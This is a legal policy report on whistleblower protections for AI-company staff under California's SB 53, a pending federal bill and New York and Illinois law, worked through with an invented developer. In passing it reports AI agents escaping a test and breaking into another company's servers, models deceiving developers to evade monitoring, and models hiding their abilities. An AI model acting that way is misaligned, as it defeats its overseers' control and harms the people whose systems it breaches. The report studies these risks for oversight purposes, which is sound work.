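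No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms by November 2026. If a court accepted the argument about consideration, former staff could criticise the company on any subject. They would still be bound by the confidentiality agreements they signed on joining, since OpenAI gave them a job in return. The argument is much weaker for researchers who accepted Google DeepMind's lifetime clause to be hired, and for Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic paid to sign, because they also received something in return.

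OpenAI has little reason to defend the terms in court now that it claims to have voided them. The former staff most likely to remain bound are those with mutual non-disparagement clauses. They would struggle to argue that they received nothing of value for signing, because OpenAI promised not to disparage them in return.

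## Who may warn, about what and to whom under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, includes protections written for AI whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the Act sets out what the developers of the most powerful models must publish and report. A shorter part, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report on those developers. Some of these employees are now protected when they warn the authorities about a danger that breaks no rule, which section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, does not cover.

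### Companies and contracts

The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates, are large frontier developers and have more duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. Others may have passed the computing threshold since, or may have passed it earlier without saying so. An employee who doesn't work on training may not know whether the Act covers her employer.

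Under section 1107.1, reproduced on the legal information site FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should also stop a company from using an agreement that an employee signed before 2026. A separate ban covers new contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting, under section 1102.5, a suspected breach of any law.

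The bans have limited effect on exit agreements because they cover only disclosures to the recipients the Act names, and the public is not one of them. OpenAI's 2024 general release let signers give information to any state or federal agency, so it might have satisfied section 1107.1 while still forbidding signers to criticise the company in public. SB 53 does not mention non-disparagement clauses.

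The word "prevents" may also cause disputes. The SEC's rule forbids companies to "impede" a report, which includes discouraging one. A developer could argue that a broad confidentiality clause with no exception for official reports discourages reports but does not prevent them. An employee could answer that courts must interpret the Act liberally, in line with its purposes.

### What staff can report

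An employee can report a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, but employees can report smaller developers too.

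A covered employee can also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The company need not have broken any rule. FindLaw's text of section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

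- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some serious harms. As LawAI points out, a human-directed attack does not count, however large, unless it involves one of the listed weapons. Two separate accidents that each killed 30 people would not count either, because neither reaches the threshold alone. The definition also excludes risks from information that is just as available elsewhere and risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

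Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property. An employee therefore can't reach the $1 billion threshold by counting the fall in the company's share price that an accident would cause. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the Act in December 2025, read this as limiting what a whistleblower could sue to recover. But these sections mention damage to property only in the definitions of harm, so the rule probably doesn't affect an employee's claim for her own lost shares.

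The Act sets no minimum probability. If an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use a model to release a virus that kills thousands, she could plausibly call that a foreseeable and material risk. But if she were almost certain that a model would cause an accident killing 40 people and injuring nobody else, she could not report it as a catastrophic risk, because 40 is below the threshold.

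An employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that what she reports shows a breach or a danger. As under section 1102.5, this means she needs facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief. LawAI regards this test as generally friendly to whistleblowers. It is harder to meet for a catastrophic risk, because the danger must be of a particular scale and come from a particular kind of event.

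### Covered employees and everyone else

Only a "covered employee" can use the protection for lawful dangers. The Act defines her as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death, injury or property damage
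- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The definition clearly covers someone on a team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond such teams. LawAI suggests that it could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects it to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but thinks the question may go to court.

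Other employees can still rely on section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report breaches of the new rules. The law therefore protects any employee who reports that a developer has broken the transparency rules, but it protects only covered employees when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no rule violation.

The lower tier is useful because the Act turns some of a company's promises into legal duties. Larkfield, the invented developer, set a limit of 10 solved tasks on its virus test, then released a model that solved 14. Before 2026, that broke no law if the limit was only a promise. Now, if Larkfield is a large frontier developer and the limit is in its published framework, breaking it is a violation, and a receptionist who learns of it can report it.

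Larkfield could change the framework first. The Act lets a large developer do this if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If Larkfield raised its limit to 15 on Monday and released the model on Tuesday, the employees could go almost a month without knowing about the change. An employee who reported a breach during that time would probably still have reasonable cause.

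The failure of Larkfield's filter, which let through 412 dangerous requests in nine hours, would be harder to report. Unless one of those requests led to serious harm, the failure is not a critical safety incident, and Larkfield would have no duty to report it to the state. To report it, an ordinary employee would have to find a promise in the framework that the failure broke.

A similar difficulty arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the Act, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI might still have had to report the incident if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

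### Who can receive a report

A covered employee can report on either subject to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to report to the company first. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

The Act doesn't define "federal authority". Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, and LawAI both question whether it includes members of Congress. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one. The state one is much more likely, because the Act refers to the state hotline and requires the state Attorney General to report on these disclosures.

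SB 53's list of protected recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who reports a breach of the law to that office is still protected, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. But a covered employee who warned it about a danger that broke no law would have no clear protection.

Once a report arrives, the Act does more to protect know-how than most earlier laws. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a rival cannot obtain them with a records request. The Attorney General may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, notes that the Attorney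 General must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. LawAI overlooks this rule when it says that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement, though it is unclear whether the rule continues after the initial review.

Unlike section 1102.5, section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets, perhaps because of these safeguards. On its wording, a covered employee at Larkfield could send the Attorney General the whole test report, including the new mix of training data, and Larkfield could not punish her for it. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations, so if the danger were lawful, Larkfield might sue her in federal court for misappropriation. She could call the lawsuit retaliation, but SB 53 gives way where federal law pre-empts it, and the outcome is uncertain. As under section 1102.5,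 she would be safer describing the danger and letting the official ask for the training mix.

### The internal channel and the notices

Large frontier developers must offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

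These duties are firmer than OpenAI's January 2026 policy, which sets no deadline for dealing with a safety concern. Larkfield's evaluator could use the channel to make sure directors learned of the score of 14, even against her managers' wishes. But the Act doesn't require anyone to act on what they learn.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that this difference can leave an employee who reports a concern without protection. For example, a tester may have an honest hunch that a model is hiding its abilities, but no evidence that would persuade a reasonable colleague. She can report it anonymously, but if the company works out who she is and dismisses her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1. The Act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify her, which may be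 easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

Frontier developers of any size must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have her acknowledge it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that all employees must receive notice, which goes further than the statute. A cautious company might follow that advice, because writing only to covered employees requires it to decide who they are and gives each recipient good evidence that she is covered.

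The yearly notice might encourage employees to use their rights, much as a message about a forgotten clause discouraged people from joining a competitor in the recruiters' experiment described earlier. Nobody has tested this, though, and the Act doesn't require a notice when someone leaves.

### What happens if the company retaliates

The Act extends California's existing rule on proof to reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

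SB 53 could matter to the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. Tomek Korbak says he spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. If he gave those warnings to his managers, and had reasonable cause to believe the problem created a danger of the kind the Act describes, they may count as protected disclosures. What he told METR would not be protected, because the Act's list of recipients does not include private organisations. If Korbak showed that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for the breach of trust it alleges.

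An employee may ask a court for a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the section. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

Such an order could be worth more to a whistleblower than the final judgment. Suppose Larkfield dismisses an evaluator whose remaining $1.5 million in equity would vest in equal monthly amounts over two years. If a judge orders Larkfield to reinstate her during the case, and the case lasts 18 months, she vests $1.125 million. Without the order, she has to hope that a court compensates her later.

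A successful plaintiff can recover reasonable legal fees. The section does not specify damages, back pay or reinstatement, and Luskin expects employees and companies to litigate over which of these are available. Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, assumes that employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer, and LawAI agrees. The Act also lets employees combine its remedies with those in other laws. Luskin notes that the Act does not stop companies from sending disputes to private arbitration, where outsiders may never hear about them.

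According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, so a developer could pay far more for failing to report an incident than for retaliating against the person who revealed it.

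### Four people at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield is a large frontier developer in California, and four people know that its new model solved 14 of the 20 virus tasks. In one version, Larkfield releases the model in breach of the limit of 10 in its framework. In the other, it has already raised the limit to 15 and published its reasons, so the release is lawful. The table shows whether each person would be protected for reporting the release.

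| Person | To the Attorney General, if the release breaks the framework | To the Attorney General, if the release is lawful | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator on the safety team | Yes | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger | No |
| Engineer on the payments team | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Probably not | No |
| Freelance tester | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No, with the same exception | No |
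| Former evaluator who left last year | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The risk evaluator is in the best position. In the lawful version, she would have to explain why she thinks a score of 14 indicates a real danger, for example because the testers found that the model could guide a non-expert through steps that normally need a specialist. A score above an old limit might not be enough on its own.

The engineer learned of the score from a colleague. If the release breaks the framework, she can report it whatever her job title. If the release is lawful, she could look for a different breach. For example, Larkfield may have told the public that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. If she has reasonable cause to believe that this is materially false, she can report the statement, with the score as evidence. She could also argue that she is a covered employee, but a payments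 engineer hardly seems responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

The freelance tester helped to produce the score and may know more about it than anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, have no protection. His best argument is that he is really an employee. LawAI thinks this could work for someone who has worked full-time for one company on a long contract, and Greenberg Traurig warns employers that California defines employees broadly. If the release breaks the framework, federal law should at least protect him from a trade-secret claim over a confidential report to an official, but Larkfield could still end his contract. The Office of Emergency Services also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but a test score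 isn't one, and the office doesn't have to review the reports it receives.

The Act doesn't make clear whether it protects the former evaluator. It defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for" certain work and does not mention people who have left. If she made her report before leaving and Larkfield later excluded her from a share sale because of it, she could argue that she was a covered employee when she made it. If she reports now, she would have to persuade a court that the protection continues after she has left. She could point to the instruction to interpret the Act liberally, and argue that the ban on contracts that prevent such reports would mean little if it ended on an employee's last day. Larkfield could answer that legislators name former employees when they intend to protect them, and that the pending federal bill does so.

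SB 53 does not protect any of the four for talking to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent and the Attorney General has done nothing. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for this kind of protection. Luskin notes that California courts already allow some claims by employees whose dismissal violates public policy, which might help someone fired for going to the press. But that remedy depends on a judge's view of the public interest and would not cancel the confidentiality clause.

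### How the bill narrowed before it passed

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. He then asked a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first combined whistleblower protections with a plan for a public computing cluster. Its three sponsors, all advocacy groups, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "company contracts may prevent" AI researchers and engineers "from reporting concerns".

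AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an archived copy of the early text, shows how much changed by September.

| | Draft of March 2025 | The Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection for reporting a lawful danger | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
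| Harm to people | Death or serious injury of more than 100 | Death or serious injury of more than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Breaches an employee could report | False or misleading statements about the management of critical risk | Any breach of the transparency rules, most of which legislators added later |
| Restrictive agreements | Bans rules and policies that prevent reports | Bans contracts too |

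Critics have focused on the first row, but other changes made the bill stronger. Legislators halved the casualty threshold and added the word "contract", which matters because the industry relies on signed agreements. The larger set of reportable breaches is probably the most useful change, since every employee can use it.

SB 53 dropped its protection for contractors late in the legislative process. A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September version still described protection for employees and contractors. By 5 September the text no longer covered contractors, and the committee that reviewed it on 11 September listed their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

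Outsiders cannot tell exactly who asked for the narrowing. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many details. Mebust acknowledged that the senator had talked to TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic gave "technical assistance". Anthropic supported the bill and, after the narrowing, praised its whistleblower protections in a letter to the committee.

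### Criticisms and replies

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Act does not cover outside evaluators, the people best placed to judge the models. These evaluators do not have the same conflicts of interest as the companies' own staff, but a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from taking a concern to a regulator or even to its own board. Koch leads the whistleblowing non-profit AIWI.

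Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that his group took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid public disputes. Another advantage, according to LawAI, is that reports from people who work on these risks should be better informed.

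Gandhi's reply is a good reason not to protect disclosures to the press, but it is less convincing about reports to the Attorney General. A freelance tester already knows the company's secrets, and a confidential report would share them with the state, not with rivals. The remaining risk is theft from the state. Industry groups warned the Assembly about cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, though they were writing about the companies' own risk reports. The risk of theft would grow with the number of reports, but California could have reduced it by accepting summaries first.

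The harm threshold has drawn criticism from both sides. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the test, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but a nervous employee reading the definition without a lawyer could easily reach the same conclusion and say nothing. Industry groups complained that the standard was too subjective, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, and wanted to keep the existing focus on illegal acts. The 50-person threshold is also less clear than it looks, because nobody can calculate whether an accident with a new technology would hurt 45 people or 55.

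The Public Press went further, reporting that the Act protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison table omits that exception and shows SB 53 as giving no protection before harm. The Public Press seems to have confused two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that list determines who is covered and what companies must report. A covered employee may report a risk, which by its nature comes before the harm. Wiener correctly told a reporter that the protection would apply "before or after". The criticism is sound for smaller dangers, though. If a covered employee expects a model to escape control and kill ten people, the company has no duty to report anything until it happens, and she has no clear protection for warning about it.

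Wiener said the Act was the first he knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that broke no law. The Public Press found that laws on aviation, cars and railways already did this and also covered contractors, as does California's law on patient care. British law has protected warnings about danger to a single person since the late 1990s. The Act is new for AI companies in California, but its threshold for protecting a warning is unusually high.

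Luskin criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people for decades. The exclusion could matter to staff who work on military contracts. Another provision limits the Act where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. It is unclear how often these contracts would conflict with a right to report, but the Act may not cover an employee with access to classified work.

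A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services cannot clearly force a company to change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A covered employee could therefore warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law and keep her job, but the launch could still go ahead. Ganz and Koch object to the Act placing the responsibility for warning on employees. Companies must publish an assessment of their models' risks, but they do not have to report a specific new danger until it has done harm.

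### Guidance and figures in the first year

The state had to build much of the system after the Act passed. Gray and Noveroske, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, reported in an undated note that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving interim contact details on its website. Ganz and Koch wrote that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cite a survey by AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, in which every respondent from the leading AI companies was "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, and those who did may be warier than their colleagues.

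CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), published in January for California lawyers, describes helping with an investigation as a protected activity, but section 1107.1 does not mention this. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body's investigation, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of the law. An evaluator who answers an official's questions about a danger that breaks no law is probably safer if she was the one who reported it.

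The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must start sending the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the reports his office has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets. It will cover only reports from covered employees, so if Larkfield's payments engineer reports a breach of the framework, the Act does not require anyone to count it.

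## The federal bill, other state laws and European Union rules

California's SB 53 leaves out many people who may know about a danger, including freelance testers and probably former staff. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover both groups nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, but Congress has not passed it. New York and Illinois protect some warnings about dangers that break no law through their general whistleblower laws. The European Union (EU) has gone further than any of them on contracts and public disclosure, though its rules cover only breaches of EU law.

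### Who could report, and about what

The federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as a start-up that builds on another company's model. At Larkfield, the invented developer, the payments engineer, the freelance tester and the former evaluator would all have the same rights as the risk evaluator.

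Whistleblowers could report an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about the theft of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets would probably qualify. The bill would have protected him for giving it to a manager, and for giving it to the board if a director counts as someone "working for" the company. It would not have protected him for sending his planning document to three outside researchers.

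They could also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind includes lawful conduct and does not require a minimum number of people to be at risk. A model that might kill ten people could qualify, although it would fall well below SB 53's threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

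They describe the bill as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger, but the text is a little narrower and covers a *failure to respond* to one. Suppose a Larkfield tester tells her manager that the model has just solved 14 of the 20 virus tasks. Larkfield's lawyers could say that she reported no violation, because the company had not yet had time to respond. A court might well reject that argument, since it would leave the first and most useful warning unprotected. She has a much clearer case once managers have refused the extra two weeks of testing. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

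The bill requires whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law and would need only to act in good faith. A tester with an honest hunch but no evidence might therefore meet Luskin's standard but not the bill's.

The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. SB 53 doesn't define its term "federal authority", which leaves unclear whether Congress counts. The federal bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to a private testing organisation such as METR. Tomek Korbak could have relied on it for the warnings he says he gave inside OpenAI, but not for what he told METR.

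A whistleblower who discloses a trade secret could still lose the bill's protection, which covers only a "lawful act". If Larkfield's evaluator gave a regulator the new mix of training data, Larkfield could argue that she had misappropriated a trade secret and so acted unlawfully. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. She could reply that the bill calls a failure to respond to a danger a violation, but this argument may fail because the bill imposes no duty to respond. A short amendment extending the immunity to any report the bill protects would solve this problem.

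### Remedies and waivers

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. She would have only 90 days to do so, because the bill uses the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, section 42121 of title 49 of the US Code. A worker who waited six months to see a lawyer would probably lose her claim. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the time limit as six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The bill also takes from the aviation law a burden of proof close to California's.

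Under the federal bill, a worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. If Larkfield dismissed an evaluator who earned $300,000 a year and she won after 18 months, it would owe her $900,000 before interest, twice the $450,000 in pay she lost. Of these remedies, SB 53 specifies only legal fees. The federal bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity that would have vested, which for many AI researchers is worth more than their salary.

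The ban on retaliation also covers the terms of "post-employment". This would give a former employee a good argument if a company excluded her from a tender offer because she had spoken to a senator. The company might answer that a share sale isn't a term of employment.

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and no agreement could require a worker to arbitrate before seeking relief. A general release like OpenAI's 2024 release could not waive her future claims under the Act. A company would probably argue that she could still give up a claim that had already arisen, because otherwise nobody could settle a dispute.

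The bill does less about the agreements that led to it. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability* quotes Grassley as saying that non-disclosure agreements stop people who know something is wrong from coming to Congress. Under the bill, a company could not use such an agreement as a defence against a retaliation claim, but it could still write one. Larkfield could keep a confidentiality clause with no exception for Congress, and no regulator could fine it under the bill. By contrast, SB 53 bans contracts that prevent protected reports, and the SEC fines companies for agreements that merely discourage them. Workers often obey clauses that courts would not enforce, so banning such clauses would probably help more people than a right to sue afterwards.

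### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, describes a letter supporting the bill that 22 groups sent to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible. Supporters of the companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 3460, include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads much of the House's work on AI.

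In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, but it did not name an objector or give a reason. A senator may object because of a bill's content, a wish to have a committee consider it first, or an unrelated dispute.

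An objection to a different AI bill that month is better documented. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring developers to install an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection does not establish that he also stopped Grassley's bill, which would not require any developer to change a model.

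Other routes through Congress have also been slow. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Separate talks on an AI safety bill between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

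Grassley's bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless the Senate and House pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to introduce it again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. That seems achievable for a bill with Republican sponsors, although the bill has not yet passed in the current Congress despite having them.

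### Arguments over the bill's scope

The most detailed criticism of the bill has come from its supporters. AIWI judges that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong whistleblower legislation, but proposes five groups of amendments, on the subjects covered, the people covered, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

One of its concerns is the evaluator contracted to test a model. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work. If Larkfield hired a freelance tester, he would be covered. If it hired a testing firm that paid the tester, Larkfield could probably end the firm's contract over his report without breaking the law. Many of the most skilled evaluators work for such organisations.

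AIWI also identifies a gap in protection for employees who report breaches of state AI law. An "AI violation" must involve a breach of federal law or a danger, so a developer that only failed to publish a framework required by SB 53 would not have committed one. The gap matters more while there are few federal AI rules.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues, including AIWI's head, Karl Koch, called the bill the strongest federal proposal but argued that it did not yet address all the pressures on AI insiders. The bill's burden of proof would help someone like the OpenAI safety executive whose dismissal they cite, but only if she had warned about a danger or a breach of federal law. They say the defence bill amendment extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already did so.

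One reasonable objection to the bill is that its definition of AI covers almost any software that learns from data, apart from common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A hospital or bank could therefore face claims over a system it bought. Paul made a similar point about the kill switch when he asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions. The objection is weaker against this bill because an employer can comply by not punishing whistleblowers, though it would still have to pay lawyers even in cases it won.

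Employers could also object to the phrase "appropriately respond". Reasonable experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and the bill would protect an employee who reported her side of such a disagreement to Congress, provided her view was reasonable. A protected channel has to allow for some mistakes, since few people would use it if they would be fired for being wrong.

The strongest objection is that reports could expose a company's know-how. SB 53 requires the state's Attorney General to weigh trade secrets and security before sharing a report, but the federal bill has no such rule. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read Larkfield's training mix aloud on the Senate floor and Larkfield could not sue over it. Congress handles many sensitive documents without this happening, but a rule that reports should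 leave out technical detail at first would reduce the risk without weakening the warning much.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report incidents to the state. An early version would also have barred developers from preventing or punishing employees' reports to the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. Legislators removed that section before they passed the bill in June 2025, and the final law has no whistleblower protection of its own.

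The loss was smaller than it looks, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who report any breach of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes members of Congress and state legislators. For reports of dangers that break no law, section 740 is much broader than SB 53, because it sets no casualty threshold and applies regardless of job title.

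Section 740 normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, a condition that SB 53 lacks. There are exceptions, for example when the danger is imminent and serious or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. An evaluator whose managers had read her report and refused more testing could probably go straight to a public body. Section 740 prohibits retaliation but has no equivalent of SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts.

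Illinois employees who report a breach of the state's frontier law, SB 315, can rely on the general Whistleblower Act, which covers reports of any breach of state or federal law. Since January 2025 the act has also covered reports based on a good-faith belief that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois is therefore another exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, although Sayidali and colleagues name only New York. Good faith is easier to show than the reasonable belief that New York requires, so a tester acting on a hunch would be better protected in Illinois. However, most of the companies that build frontier models have their main offices in California, and their employees there normally rely on California law.

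### Federal pre-emption

Grassley's bill contains no clause on state law, so it would pre-empt (override) SB 53 and section 740 only where they directly conflicted with it. Otherwise, those laws would stay in place and the bill would add to their protections.

A different proposal, the Great American AI Act, threatens state protections. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, and would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Congress could renew the override and that, according to Trahan's office, it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California,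 New York and Illinois. The override would not apply to general consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws.

SB 53's whistleblower sections are harder to classify. They are part of the Labor Code, so an employee could argue that they regulate employment rather than model development. A company could answer that they apply only to frontier developers and belong to an Act about frontier models. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would be much safer, because it applies to every employer.

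If the override did reach SB 53, Larkfield's payments engineer, who reports a breach of a published framework, might lose little protection. Section 1102.5 also protects reports that a company has broken federal law, and the new framework rules would be federal. The risk evaluator would lose her protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, unless Congress replaced it. The draft includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's stronger. Congress could avoid the problem by passing his bill together with any override.

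The draft was later split into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on it in November and that the separate bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

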